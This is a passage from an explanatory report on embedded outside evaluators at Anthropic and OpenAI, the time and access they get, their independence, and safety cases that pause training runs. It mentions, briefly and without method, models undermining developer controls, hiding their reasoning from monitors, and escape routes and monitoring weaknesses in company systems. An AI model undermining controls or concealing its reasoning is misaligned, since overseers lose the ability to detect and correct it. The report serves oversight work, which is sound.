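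Evaluators outside the company still have to work much faster. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got only four days. It noted in its disclosure that, according to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

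Amodei pledged on September 12, 2026, to embed evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. By mid-November, both companies had begun or announced such work.

| Company | Evaluator | Team or length | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people | Assess risks from the company's models and practices |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Look for attempts by models to undermine their alignment or controls |
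| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks | Review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| OpenAI | METR | Two assessments | Examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Researchers on site | Study models' internal activity during training |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access to the company on October 15. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the METR team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, for instance, needs Anthropic's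 approval to publish.

OpenAI named its four evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators can see some of the checkpoints, source code and training data that OpenAI's researchers use, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But researchers interviewed for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this fell far short of Altman's promise. Apollo's staff can freely discuss their work only with employees OpenAI has approved, and none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

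#### Whether embedded evaluators gain useful time

The pilots are too new to have shown whether they improve release decisions, but there are reasons to expect better evaluations. METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic in March found weaknesses in monitoring that the company did not know about. Four months is about 85 working days, more than ten times what Apollo had with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will examine training, evaluations and internal deployment, so it may be able to run the kind of longer experiment it had no time for in January.

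Working inside a company does not help outside researchers much if the visit is short. Those who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

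A long assessment can also end too late to inform the decisions it was meant for. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, the lead would change two or three times during Apollo's four-month assessment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter study that could still end after the release of a model it examined. Embedded evaluators therefore need to report urgent findings to decision-makers as soon as they have them, without waiting for the public report.

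According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But the delay applies only to publishing the findings, so people may be using the model while OpenAI fixes it. The announced arrangements also don't appear to let assessors delay a release or a training run.

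Evaluators can also schedule assessments independently of model launches. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whole companies and their most capable internal models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. Evaluators then have no launch date to meet and can cover models that a company never releases. A dangerous model could still appear between reports, so companies would need to test new models in the meantime.

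Evaluators may also lose independence when they work closely with a company. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, though it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies under a business relationship. More than 100 researchers asked in a public letter that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture does not seem to meet.

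### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular step is safe. If a developer requires one before a training run continues, the run pauses at an agreed point until someone has accepted the argument. People can then deliberate before the model becomes more capable, and if a test is unfinished, the run stays paused instead of proceeding without the evidence.

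Apollo's work at OpenAI shows what such an argument might contain. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo will assess:

- training did not reward the model for undermining its developers' controls;
- strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour;
- the model has not attempted it during internal use;
- its reasoning would reveal an attempt.

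A reviewer can check each claim separately and ask for more evidence where the evidence is weakest. For example, if the model has learned to hide its reasoning, the last claim fails, and the absence of observed attempts is also less reassuring.

The delay depends on how often the run has to stop. If reviewers need five days at each of three checkpoints, a 90-day run takes 105 days. The developer can shorten the reviews by preparing most of the argument beforehand and updating only what has changed.

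There is little evidence yet on whether safety cases prevent harm. OpenAI's safety cases for its training runs now include searches for escape routes. But after the first search, METR and Redwood Research reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, so even a careful internal review can miss problems.

The argument may also depend on premises that nobody can verify. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind forecasts of dangerous abilities, including one about the gap between a precursor ability and the dangerous one. If the assumptions were independent and each were 95% likely to hold, the chance that all seven hold would be about 70%. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify their assumptions, that outside experts review them, and that regulators be able to stop development if the justification is inadequate. Some training runs might then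 have to stop for a long time, because Barnett and Thiergart think several of the assumptions currently have no good justification.

A company that both writes and approves its own safety case can lower the standard when a competitor is close. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that in a mature system, a potentially risky training run could require approval from an external auditor or a regulator. Such approval would be much faster if embedded evaluators reviewed the evidence while the developer was still collecting it.
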